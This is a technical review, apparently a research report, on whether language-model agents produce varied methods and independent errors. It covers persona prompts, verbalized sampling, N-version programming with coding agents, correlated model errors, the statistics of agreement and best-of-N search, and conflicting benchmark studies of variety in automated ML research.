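Raising the temperature has produced only small measured gains in variety. Jiang and colleagues raised it to 2.0 and kept the text coherent with a filter called min-p, which drops tokens that are far less likely than the leading one. Near-identical answers became rarer, but 61 percent of pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues object that this result is weak evidence about other settings, since human ratings collected by the inventors of min-p show no gain in variety from it. Deng and colleagues also found that a higher temperature did not close the gap in variety between models and people. All these tests used chat requests or product ideas, where an incoherent sentence does less harm than a broken training script would in automated research.

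### Giving each session a persona

A persona is a short description of a person that the prompt tells the model to adopt. Deng and colleagues gave each GPT-4o session a different persona, drawing 99 at random from a public collection of over 200,000. They included a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding and an award-winning ink chemist. These personas raised the number of distinct combinations from 89 to 208, which closed the gap with the 99 people. Personas of famous fitness entrepreneurs raised it only to 164, perhaps because such people appear in similar texts. With gpt-5.6-sol, ordinary personas had a smaller advantage.

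The persona stays in the prompt for the whole session and keeps later ideas close to it. Each new idea added an average of 1.02 new categories without a persona and 0.88 with an ordinary one. The model made up for this when it first listed ten short titles, revised them to be bolder and more distinct, and then wrote out the ideas. In groups of 83, sessions with both a persona and this procedure covered 240 combinations, compared with 196 for people. People who followed a similar procedure gained nothing from it.

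Personas have to differ from one another to make the ideas more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues gave 15 models the same persona, a poet known for startling imagery, and asked for metaphors on 12 topics. The number of directions in which the answers' embeddings varied almost tripled, from 44 to 120, but the effective number of ideas only went from 3.3 to 4.0, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Most of the new variety was apparently in the wording. The share of answers with no identifiable central idea also rose, from 20 percent to about 40 percent under the most effective prompt rewordings, which may mean that quality fell.

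The closest evidence on research ideas comes from Xu and colleagues, who used profiles of real researchers in much the same way. Single suggestions based on coarse profiles had an average similarity of 0.704 to their nearest neighbours. Using detailed profiles and choosing the best-rated of several candidates lowered this to 0.663. Penalising similar directions then produced a larger drop, to 0.608, but this requires someone to coordinate the sessions. Neither experiment shows whether personas lead to better research, and Deng and colleagues leave open how useful their products would be.

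### Asking for several ideas with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues call their own remedy verbalized sampling. The prompt asks for several answers, such as five, with a probability for each. It can also ask only for unlikely answers, such as those below 10 percent. They reason that a sharpened model gives the most typical response to any request, so asking for one joke produces the most typical joke, while asking for a distribution of jokes produces a distribution. When they asked Claude-4-Sonnet to name American states with probabilities, the probabilities were close to how often each state's name appears in a large collection of training text.

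In poems, stories and jokes, this made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as asking for one at a time. Another model judged the basic version's answers to be somewhat lower in quality, though the drop was smaller for larger models. In the larger models, versions that added step-by-step reasoning or several rounds improved quality instead of lowering it.

Much of the benefit seems to come from asking for a list. People rated the variety of jokes at 1.83 out of 4 for single requests, 2.93 for a plain list and 3.01 for a list with probabilities. Adding probabilities made more difference for poems, where the ratings were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no gain from adding them on simple questions with many right answers. With 100 answers from GPT-4o, a plain list covered 93 percent of the possibilities, and a list with probabilities covered 87 percent.

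Verbalized sampling has also been tested on machine-learning research. In *Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery*, Juneja, Jain and colleagues (2026) built an agent in which OpenAI's o3 lists several hypotheses with probabilities, a separate program draws one, and Gemini 3 Flash writes the code. They left the draw to a program because o3 tended to pick the first item on its own list. On a scale where 0 is the starting program and 1 is the best human result, removing verbalized sampling lowered the score from 0.81 to 0.51 on a task classifying brain activity, and from 0.89 to 0.61 on one reading old Japanese script.

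Verbalized sampling improved quality by a large amount here, but these results may overstate how much it would help elsewhere. On the brain-activity task, three rival systems without it scored between 0.74 and 0.77 on the same scale, so an agent can do fairly well without verbalized sampling if its designers didn't build the rest of the search around it. The test also covers only the ideas within one run. Separate copies of an agent will tend to write similar lists, so most of the difference between them comes from the random draw.

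### Training that rewards variety

If training causes the narrowing, a different reward might prevent it. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes two approaches. DivPO changes how training examples are selected so that good but rare answers are kept. CRPO rewards novelty and surprise as well as usefulness. Both target creative and open-ended writing.

Si and colleagues tried to keep a model's research ideas varied by reducing an idea's reward if it was similar to other ideas. They saw no clear gain in the first rounds and stopped. Adding earlier ideas to the prompt and rewarding longer reasoning did no better. Because they stopped early, their result is weak evidence against a similarity penalty. The collapse onto a few ideas that they wanted to prevent built up over dozens of rounds.

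Juneja and colleagues got a better result without rewarding variety. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on its own experiments while it searched. An idea earned a full point if its score was in the top 30 percent of everything tried so far, nothing if it only beat the starting program, and a negative reward if it failed or made things worse. Each run still covered between 6 and 10 kinds of strategy, and on three of the four tasks they measured, the ideas became more varied during training. The average best result also rose from 0.72 to 1.01, on the scale where 1 is the best human result.

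The rising threshold may explain part of the difference from Si and colleagues' experiment. A safe tweak that scores a full point early on no longer does so once better results accumulate, whereas under a plain average it gets the same reward in every round. But Juneja and colleagues also used verbalized sampling during training and let each idea build on earlier programs, so their experiment doesn't show which of these changes kept the ideas varied.

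## Are agents built on different models more independent of one another?

There is only mildly encouraging evidence that agents built on different models choose more varied methods than copies of one model, which may share its habits. Claude Code and Codex built similar programs for the Quran task, and different models' research ideas overlap. But agents that use the same method can still make different mistakes, which is what matters when they check one another's work. Software engineers have studied shared mistakes for decades through N-version programming.

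### Twenty-seven programmers, one specification

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification without consulting each other. All the versions run at once, and a majority vote decides the output, so the other versions can outvote a fault in any one of them. If each of three versions fails on a fraction p of inputs, and the failures are independent, the vote fails on a fraction

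3p² − 2p³,

because at least two versions have to fail together. When p is one in a thousand, this is about three in a million.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. At two universities, 27 students each wrote a program that decides from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The program checks 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given size. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program.

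Let p_i be the share of inputs on which program i fails. If failures are independent, the chances that no program fails on an input, that exactly one fails, and that two or more fail are

P₀ = Π (1 − p_i),

P₁ = Σ p_i Π_{j≠i} (1 − p_j),

P₂₊ = 1 − P₀ − P₁.

Multiplying P₂₊ by a million gives the expected number of inputs on which at least two programs fail. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates this number as 127 for the students' programs. The actual number was 1,255, even though 23 of the 27 programs were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

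The students had not copied from each other, and programs from both universities shared faults. For example, some students tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. The formula is wrong because it treats every input as equally difficult. Suppose 1 percent of inputs are hard, and each program fails on a random half of those and on nothing else. Each program then fails on 0.5 percent of inputs, so the formula predicts that two programs will fail together on 0.0025 percent. They actually fail together on 0.25 percent, a hundred times as many.

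### The same test with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with agents instead of students. They used five harnesses (Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) and 23 models, and had each model write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then tested on a million random inputs.

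Most of the programs were excellent, and 27 of them never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. This comparison understates the problem because a single bad program failed on 10,469 inputs, which raised the number of joint failures expected by chance. Without that program, the expected number falls to about 31, while at least 419 joint failures remain.

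The programs also tended to fail on the same inputs. Twenty-one programs failed on at least one input, and in 121 of the 210 possible pairs of these programs, both failed on exactly the same inputs. This is only possible if 16 of the programs shared one set of failures and two of the other five shared a different set.

Voting still helped when Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible votes of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a vote, and 11,844 of the votes (68 percent) never failed, compared with 56 percent of single programs. Much of the fall in the average came from outvoting the one bad program, since the other 47 averaged only about 173 failures. If the programs had failed independently, the average vote would have failed on about 0.3 inputs instead of 131. The clearest benefit was protection against a very bad program, since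 the worst vote failed 419 times and the worst program failed 10,469 times.

### Changing the language, the harness or the model

The pairs show how much it helped to change the language or the harness:

| Pairs in which both programs failed | Share with identical failures |
|---|---|
| Same harness | 34 of 52 (65%) |
| Different harnesses | 87 of 158 (55%) |
| Same language | 40 of 64 (63%) |
| Different languages | 81 of 146 (55%) |

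Neither change made much difference. The experiment can't isolate the effect of the model, because most harnesses ran only their own company's models. The table also leaves out programs that never failed, including all 11 accepted programs from Codex. Switching to another agent could therefore remove the shared error, but if the new agent's program failed too, it usually failed in the same way.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, did separate the model from the other factors. Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 programming-contest problems in five languages and with three styles of prompt. The researchers then measured how much of the benefit expected from independent failures a vote actually delivered. If voting raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.90, for instance, and independent failures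 would have raised it to 0.93, the vote delivered 40 percent of the possible gain. For votes of three, the results were:

| What varied | All three the same | At least two different |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 27% | 44% |
| Language | 37% | 44% |
| Style of prompt | 41% | 44% |

Changing the model helped most, but it still delivered less than half of the possible gain. The result also depended on which models were paired. GPT-OSS and Gemini-2.0-flash, the pair with the least similar failures, delivered 59 percent of the possible gain. Even the most reliable pair, GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1-mini, was right slightly less often (97 percent of the time) than GPT-OSS alone (98 percent). Many of the twelve models were small or already dated, so the exact percentages may not hold for today's strongest models.

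### Errors that come from the task

Most of the faulty agent programs in the launch experiment made the same geometry mistake. Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but the smallest circle that contains them can be much smaller. For example, the points (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0.1) lie almost in a line, so the circle through all three has a radius of about 5, but a circle of radius 1 contains them. If the limit is 2, a program with this mistake wrongly reports that the points don't fit.

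Ron and colleagues trace most of the failures to weaknesses in the specification, but that explanation fits this mistake poorly, because the requirement is clear and the geometry is easy to get wrong. Knight and Leveson likewise thought that none of the shared faults they described came from the specification, which an earlier experiment had already helped to correct. Two other conditions, which concern angles, were ambiguous. A programmer can measure the angle on either side of a corner, and with the rounding that the task requires, the two choices give different answers in borderline cases. Clearer wording would fix that ambiguity but might not prevent the mistake with the circles.

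Vague instructions can also produce agreement. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B to solve small programming tasks ten times each. One task asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude's programs always returned the largest number of any kind, but the task's author had wanted the largest whole number. When the researchers made the descriptions ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory, on 23 to 55 percent of tasks all ten of a model's programs behaved identically and were wrong. Ten matching answers from one model are therefore poor evidence that it has understood the request.

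A second model may expose such an error. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) reports that when one model keeps repeating a wrong solution, other models often don't make the same mistake. But as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out, using different models can't repair a fault in the specification. A research agent's equivalent of the specification includes the dataset and the scoring program, and an error in either can mislead every model that uses it.

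Changing the model can matter more when the task leaves the method open. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), agents built on two Claude and two Qwen models each tested a given hypothesis on a given dataset, using methods they chose themselves. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) reports that the agents' conclusions varied about as much as those of human analysts in similar studies, and that the choice of model influenced the conclusion even among analyses with sound methods. Using several models is worthwhile in such cases because repeated runs of one model may all favor the same conclusion.

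### How far language models share errors

Studies of question answering cover many more models than the programming experiments. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average. Random choice would give 33 percent, but some agreement above that is expected because question writers try to make some wrong options tempting. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. For code, however, Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had more distinctive failures, so it isn't safe to assume that better models will be either more or less independent.

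Error correlation can also fall without making joint errors much rarer. Suppose two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show that both accept the same false claim at the rate

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models each accept 20 percent of false claims and the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.36, both accept 9.8 percent of them, compared with 4 percent if their errors were independent. Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces the shared errors to 8.2 percent. Keeping ρ at 0.36 but lowering each model's error rate to 15 percent reduces them to 6.8 percent. A more accurate second model can therefore be a better check than one whose errors are less correlated with the first model's.

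Gorbett and colleagues found a similarly small effect in 15 open models. They applied a simple classifier to each model's internal activity to judge which claims the model accepted. Pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both models accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With a second type of classifier, that rate rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 percent.

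Comparing models in pairs can also understate how often they all fail on the same question. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 percent, whereas the correlations between pairs predicted 2.3 percent. Voting among the models cannot produce the right answer to these problems. Seventeen is a small number, and any mistakes in the answer key would inflate it, but Chen also found more joint failures than predicted on programming problems.

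### What agreement is worth as evidence

Suppose ten agents test the claim that a new training method beats an old one, and the claim starts with an even chance of being true. Each agent confirms a true claim 80 percent of the time and a false one 20 percent of the time. If the agents are independent, each confirmation quadruples the odds that the claim is true. Ten confirmations give odds of 4¹⁰, or about a million to one.

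Now add a 5 percent chance that the agents share a flaw, such as a faulty scoring program, that makes all of them confirm the claim whether or not it is true. The chance that all ten confirm a false claim is then

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2¹⁰ ≈ 0.050,

and the chance that all ten confirm a true one is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.152.

The probability that the claim is true is 0.152 / (0.152 + 0.050), or only 75 percent. The same calculation for smaller groups gives:

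| Agents, all confirming | Probability the claim is true, if independent | With a 5% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 77% |
| 3 | 98.5% | 90% |
| 10 | 99.9999% | 75% |

When the flaw may be present, ten confirmations are weaker evidence than three. Ten fallible agents without the flaw would all confirm a true claim only 11 percent of the time, so unanimity is a sign of the flaw. If nine confirmed and one disagreed, the flaw could not be present, and the claim would be 99.998 percent likely to be true. The difference between three and ten confirmations is smaller for more reliable agents. If each were right 95 percent of the time, three confirmations would make the claim 94.5 percent likely, and ten would make it 92.5 percent likely. Even agents that were always right without the flaw could not raise the probability above about 95 percent.

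The example follows *Too good to be true*, in which Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) applied the same reasoning to police line-ups. Using error rates from experiments with eyewitnesses, they found that if 1 percent of line-ups are biased towards the suspect, no number of unanimous witnesses can establish guilt with 95 percent certainty.

Real models also lose much of the value of agreement. In Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were logically related. A panel of k judges whose errors have an average correlation φ is worth about

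k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. Here φ was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 2.2 votes, and no number of similar models could be worth more than 1/φ, or 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, compared with 99.99 percent expected under independence. The corresponding number of effective votes for human annotators was 5.8, though the comparison favours people, because Kohli defined the correct answer as the majority view of 100 of them.

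Separating the sources of error helps more than adding agents. If the ten agents in the example form two groups of five, and each group has an independent 5 percent chance of a flaw, unanimous confirmation makes the claim 98 percent likely to be true instead of 75 percent. Giving each group a different model makes the groups independent only if the flaw lies in the models. Ten agents on ten different models that share one faulty scoring program still count as a single group.

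## Does less variety lead to worse results?

When agents check claims, shared errors make their agreement weak evidence. But agents are often used to search for a good program, and the operator keeps only the best attempt. Similarity then does harm only if it lowers the best result, which depends on how far the best attempt rises above the average one.

### What a hundred similar attempts are worth

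Suppose N agents attempt a task, their scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and every pair of scores has correlation r. The score of agent i can then be written as

X_i = μ + σ(√r Z₀ + √(1 − r) Z_i),

where the Z's are independent standard normal numbers. Z₀ is the luck that all the agents share. If they all use boosted trees, for example, it includes how well boosted trees happen to suit the dataset. Z_i is agent i's own luck. Choosing the best attempt can't improve the shared part, so the expected best score is

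μ + σ √(1 − r) m_N,

where m_N is the expected largest of N independent standard normal numbers. Biau (2026), in *The Random Analyst*, derives this result for searches through many statistical analyses. In standard deviations, the expected best exceeds the mean by these amounts:

| Attempts | Independent | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
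| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 1.12 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 1.45 |

When attempts have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, the best of a hundred is about as good as the best of five independent attempts (1.12 against 1.16). Matching the best of ten independent attempts would take about 2,000 correlated ones.

Correlation harms averages and votes even more. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) derives the same formula for them that Kohli used for panels of judges. Under that formula, a hundred attempts with a correlation of 0.8 count as only 1.25 independent ones, and adding more attempts would not raise that number. The best of N attempts has no such ceiling, but it improves slowly as N grows.

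The formula assumes that every attempt has the same expected score however varied the group is. In practice, a prompt that makes agents more varied may also push some of them towards worse methods. Lowering r from 0.8 to 0.5 raises the best of 100 attempts by 0.65 standard deviations, but the best of three by only 0.22. If the prompt lowers the average score by more than this gain, the best attempt gets worse. In *AutoAlphaBench* (2026), where agents choose and test investment hypotheses, one way of organising the research made the agents' work more varied but lowered its average quality.

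Real scores are often far from normally distributed. Lin, Ramani and colleagues (2026), in *ROAR*, pooled 928 runs of automated research systems and examined 24 configurations that had at least ten runs each. In 12 of them, the final scores clearly fell into more than one cluster. On a knapsack-packing problem, most runs scored either about 0 or at least 99. For all-or-nothing tasks like this, the useful measure is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. Suppose a method family works on half of all tasks and fails completely on the rest. Ten agents that all use it will succeed on half the tasks. If five of them switch to a second family that also works on half the tasks, independently of the first, the group will succeed on three quarters.

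The formula also assumes that the operator can tell which attempt is best. If the measured scores are noisy, the attempt with the highest score may only be the luckiest. Biau gives an example with 2,981 analyses of an effect whose true size is zero, each using 100 observations. A single analysis has a standard error of 0.1, but the largest estimate averages about 0.35. Correlation shrinks this false gain by the same factor, √(1 − r), as a real one. A varied set of attempts can therefore produce a better top score than a uniform set even when none of its programs is better. Testing the winner on fresh data removes the false gain.

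### When similarity does no harm

Agents lose nothing by agreeing on the best method. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the most successful runs mostly used designs close to published ones. If the agents had avoided such designs for the sake of variety, they would probably have missed most of those successes.

Similarity also matters less when a long run achieves much more than a short one, because extra attempts have to share the budget. Taking the better of two runs adds 0.56 √(1 − r) standard deviations to the expected result, which is 0.56 for independent runs and 0.25 if r is 0.8. If halving a run's budget lowers its expected result by 0.4 standard deviations, two independent runs are better than one long run, but two runs with an r of 0.8 are worse.

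Lin and colleagues tested such a split by replaying stored runs. They compared a single run of 50 steps with an alternative that divided the 50 steps among several shorter runs, abandoning any that had stopped improving. On a problem about packing shapes made of joined squares, the alternative scored 18.9 points higher, with a 95 percent interval from 11.6 to 25.6. On the knapsack problem it scored 16.9 points higher, but the interval included zero. These gains required no new methods or prompts, but they did require runs of the same agent to end in different places. The test covered 12 of 17 eligible configurations, because in the other five the best score hardly varied between runs and a restart could not have helped. Such sameness can be harmless, as in two knapsack configurations where every run reached the top cluster.

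Early progress is also a reason to favour shorter runs. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), ten teams of agents looked for training methods that would correct known faults in language models. On average, they reached about 80 percent of their final score in the first quarter of the run. The paper attributes this to the exploratory phase, but its measurements give little support to that explanation, because the variety of methods stayed near half its maximum throughout and declined only slightly. The teams may simply have found the easy gains first.

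### Three arguments from human research

*Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) gives the classic argument for keeping some variety. In its main model, members of an organisation gradually adopt a shared set of beliefs, and the organisation updates that set by learning from members whose beliefs are more accurate. If everyone adopts the shared beliefs quickly, the organisation stops learning because nobody disagrees any more. Slow learners keep their own beliefs long enough for the organisation to learn from them. When members learn quickly, some staff turnover also helps because newcomers bring different beliefs, even though they know less on average than the people they replace.

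Turnover would not work this way for agents, because a new copy of a model has the same training, and so the same beliefs, as the copy it replaces. March's result also concerns what the organisation knows in the long run, whereas a research agent may have 24 hours. And March's model describes learning from a shared record, so it applies to teams that exchange results and has little bearing on isolated runs.

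March's second model is closer to the situation of an operator who keeps only the best of many separate runs. In that model, many competitors are trying to finish first, so a wide spread of possible results matters more than a high average.

Some evidence from agents supports the general advice to balance exploration with the pursuit of immediate gains. *JANUS* (2026) tested a system that predicts how useful each proposed experiment will be. The full version, which adjusted the balance as it went along, did better on three research tasks than either a version that favoured immediate gains or one that favoured exploration.

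Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, asks how a scientific community should divide its effort. In one example, an experiment by Lavoisier lowers the probability of the phlogiston theory of burning from 0.51 to 0.49. If every chemist works on the more probable theory, they all soon abandon phlogiston, and nobody is left working on a theory that is almost as likely to be true.

The cost of such uniformity is easy to calculate. Suppose method A is the right one with probability 0.51 and method B with probability 0.49, and each agent using the right method succeeds 30 percent of the time. If ten agents all use A, the chance that at least one succeeds is

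0.51 × (1 − 0.7¹⁰) ≈ 0.50.

If five agents use each method, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 0.83. If A has a 0.95 probability of being the right method, an even split still gives 0.83, but using A alone gives 0.92. If the probabilities are the original 0.51 and 0.49, but each agent has only a 0.02 chance of success with the right method, A alone gives 0.093 and an even split gives 0.096. Dividing the work helps most when the methods are about equally promising and adding more agents to one method helps little.

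Kitcher argued that ambition can lead scientists to divide their effort sensibly among methods. In the example, each of ten scientists on method A has a 5 percent chance of winning the credit, and one who moved to B alone would have a 15 percent chance. Isolated copies of a model have no such incentive and are more like Kitcher's chemists, who each follow the same evidence to the same theory. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, argues that even among people the division of effort depends on institutions as well as individual incentives. For agents, the operator has to divide the effort, by assigning directions or setting up a random draw.

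An operator also needs to know roughly how promising each method is, which is often what the research is meant to find out. Weisberg and Muldoon criticised Kitcher's model and proposed an alternative, described on the project page *Division of Cognitive Labor*. They treat research approaches as points on a landscape whose heights scientists learn only by exploring it. This describes an agent facing an unfamiliar dataset better than Kitcher's model does.

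In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) apply such arguments to AI and expect breakthroughs to come from diverse groups of models rather than a single very capable one. They claim that diverse groups consider more hypotheses, are slower to settle on a misleading answer, and can let some members be cautious while others take risks. They use research on stomach ulcers as an example of settling too early. Early evidence favoured excess acid as the cause, and research on bacteria nearly disappeared, but a few dissenters eventually showed that bacteria were responsible.

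Such cases show that dissent can be worthwhile, but not how often it is. To estimate that fairly, we would also need to count the minority theories that took years of work and turned out to be wrong.

Singer and Garzino Demo also rely on a theorem by Hong and Page that a diverse group can outperform a group of the best individual problem solvers. The theorem assumes that whenever one solver gets stuck before reaching the best solution, another can improve on its answer. Current models may not meet this condition, since Chen found mathematics problems on which every model failed, and using a variety of models does not fix a weakness they all share.

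Direct evidence on mixed teams is encouraging but limited. In *The Interaction Tax* (2026), every team built on a single model scored zero on at least one task. In a controlled test on three tasks, mixing models raised the quality score by 0.188, with a confidence interval from 0.073 to 0.299. The researchers had selected tasks on which scores varied, so the average benefit over all tasks is probably smaller. The agents' solutions also became more alike once the agents discussed them. Singer and Garzino Demo expect AI teams to avoid most of the problems of human teamwork, but cheap computing doesn't prevent this loss of variety.

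### The case that variety helps

Audran-Reiss and colleagues published the main experiment on this question in November 2025. They collected 11,000 runs, containing about 1.2 million programs, on the 75 tasks of MLE-bench. Six models ran in the AIDE harness and in two versions of AIRA, a harness that Toledo and colleagues designed. Each run began with up to five drafts. The researchers recorded each draft's planned architecture and calculated the Shannon entropy of these choices for each agent.

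Agents with higher entropy tended to win more medals. The correlation was even stronger when the researchers measured success by average score or by rank among the human entrants. But the agents formed two clusters, with OpenAI's o3 and two gpt-oss models high in both variety and medals, and Llama Maverick, Devstral and CWM low in both. A model that knows more about machine learning will probably think of more architectures and also write better code, so a correlation across six models can't show that variety causes success.

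Comparing harnesses that use the same language model avoids part of this problem. With o3 in AIDE, two models, LightGBM (a program for boosted trees) and EfficientNet, accounted for 43 percent of the models planned in first drafts. In AIRA, it took nine models to reach that share. To encourage variety, AIRA describes its earlier drafts to the language model, asks for a different approach each time, and requests one minimal, two moderately complex and two advanced first drafts.

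Toledo and colleagues raised the medal rate on the 22 Lite tasks from 39.6 to 47.7 percent with their best combination of operations and search policy. They changed several parts of the harness together, so this gain can't be credited to variety either.

Audran-Reiss and colleagues therefore changed the variety directly. They ran DeepSeek R1 in both versions of AIRA, one greedy and one with a tree search that also revisits less successful branches. Each version attempted the 22 Lite tasks ten times. To make low-variety agents, they removed the request for different approaches and the complexity instructions, and told the model to propose ideas similar to its earlier drafts. The low-variety agents used no more than two architectures in their first five drafts on 70 percent of tasks, compared with 40 percent for the normal agents.

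The medal rate fell by 6.9 percentage points with greedy search and by 8.4 with tree search. The share of runs that produced a valid submission fell from 98 percent to 92 and 90 percent, respectively. This is good evidence that the new prompt made these agents perform worse.

About half of the lost medals came from the two text-conversion tasks on which the low-variety agents kept trying T5 and running out of time. If the share was exactly half, the medal rate fell by about 40 percentage points on those two tasks and by about 4 on the other twenty. Variety seems to have helped mainly by giving agents a fallback. The normal agents sometimes failed with T5 too, but they also tried something they could finish. Audran-Reiss and colleagues give the same explanation, and they expect fallbacks to matter less as agents become better programmers.

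Under the complexity instructions, the normal agents had to make their first draft as simple as possible, and a simple program is likely to finish in time. The low-variety agents had no such instructions, so some of their failures may have come from the lack of a simple first draft rather than from the similarity of the five ideas. An experiment that kept the complexity instructions and asked only for similar methods would separate the two causes.

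The experiment also compares agents encouraged to vary with agents ordered not to, but it has no group that receives no instruction about variety. A difference between the two groups would not show that encouragement helps, because making agents repeat themselves can do harm even if extra encouragement does no good.

In an appendix on temperature, Audran-Reiss and colleagues removed all three of AIRA's devices for encouraging variety without asking for similar ideas. But they used the resulting agent only to compare temperatures above and below the recommended 0.6. Temperature had no effect on the medal rate, the share of valid submissions, the average score or the rank among human entrants. Only the Elo rating, which is based on head-to-head comparisons between agents, improved at higher temperatures. With five measures, one such result could easily be due to chance.

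The lack of an effect is hard to interpret because the appendix doesn't report whether temperature changed the variety of architectures. Unless it did, the test isn't evidence about the effect of variety. If variety did increase, the benefit may have been small, or, as Audran-Reiss and colleagues suspect, errors in the code may have cancelled it.

Other studies have tried to add variety instead of removing it. Cai and colleagues report gains from splitting long runs into branches that start with a cleared context, and Anthropic has compared teams with and without assigned directions. In *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026), however, GPT-5 in the AIDE harness explored solutions that were more unusual than those of human medallists on the same tasks, but this did not lead to better scores. Among the human medallists, the gold medal solutions were the most unusual.

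### The case that variety makes no difference

*FML-bench*, published in May 2026, is the strongest evidence on the other side. It contains 18 machine-learning research tasks, such as making a classifier fairer or protecting the privacy of its training data. Each task starts from a working program. Six agents, all using GPT-5.4, attempted every task three times, with up to 100 experiments per run and 324 runs in total. They used the same code editor and testing software, so differences between them should come from how they chose what to try.

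The score is the improvement over the starting program on hidden test data, expressed on most tasks as a share of the metric's full range. To measure variety, the researchers embedded every working program in a run, grouped similar programs into clusters, and divided the number of clusters by the number of programs.

| Agent | How it searches | Average improvement | Clusters per 100 working programs |
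|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v2 | Tree search in four stages | 0.193 | 4.7 |
| Autoresearch | Keeps a change only if the score improves | 0.192 | 3.4 |
| AIDE | Improves the best program or repairs a broken one | 0.178 | 3.6 |
| OpenEvolve | Evolves several populations of programs | 0.151 | 8.0 |
| The AI Scientist v1 | Tests a list of ideas one by one | 0.132 | 6.3 |
| AIRA | Tree search that also revisits weaker branches | 0.132 | 4.1 |

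The simple greedy agent, Autoresearch, had the fewest clusters, but its results almost matched those of the most complex agent. OpenEvolve had the most clusters and came fourth. Across all 324 runs, the rank correlation between clusters per program and final improvement was 0.012, practically zero. The correlation was also close to zero within both the more productive and the less productive halves of the tasks, and it was not significant for any single agent.

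*FML-bench* also reports that early convergence predicted success, but it means convergence of the score, not the method. The strongest predictor was the best score so far, averaged over the run (correlation 0.784). That average includes the final score, so some correlation is inevitable. Runs that beat the starting program sooner also tended to finish higher. Neither finding shows that agents should settle on one approach early. Autoresearch found its best program at step 91 on average, so it was still making progress near the end.

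Two other measures suggest that the direction of a search matters a little. Runs that moved further from the starting program tended to do slightly better (correlation 0.115), and runs that scattered in many directions tended to do slightly worse (−0.140). A search can go far while staying within a few clusters, as the second version of The AI Scientist did.

The near-zero correlation doesn't rule out a benefit from variety. The possible improvement ranged from about 0.01 on one image task to about 0.9 on a task of making a language model forget selected facts. When the tasks are pooled, a run's rank depends mostly on its task, which can hide a modest effect of variety within tasks. Comparing runs on the same task would be fairer, but three runs per agent leave little data for this.

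The ranking of agents also depends heavily on a few tasks. Two of the 18, one on privacy and one on continual learning, account for about four fifths of the gap in average improvement between Autoresearch and AIRA.

Greedy search did best on tasks where small changes often helped. The researchers divided the tasks by how much improvement the agents had found for a given amount of code change. On the nine tasks with more improvement, Autoresearch, which uses greedy search, had the highest average, 0.349. On the other nine, it averaged 0.035 and came sixth out of seven, while the second version of The AI Scientist averaged 0.067 and OpenEvolve averaged 0.062.

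The researchers built the seventh agent, AdaptiveSearch, to test this pattern. It searches greedily until its score has barely improved for 50 steps, then starts up to three branches, each required to begin with a different kind of mechanism. It had the highest average both overall (0.208) and on the less productive tasks (0.071), and came a close second on the others. This fits the idea that variety becomes useful once small changes stop working. But the researchers divided the tasks into these two groups using results from the same runs, and a lead of 0.015 is small when one agent's results on a single task can vary by 0.2 or more between runs.

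### Why the two studies disagree

The studies differ in almost every respect that could matter:

| | Audran-Reiss and colleagues | *FML-bench* |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Kaggle competitions | Research programs to improve |
| Starting point | No solution | A working program |
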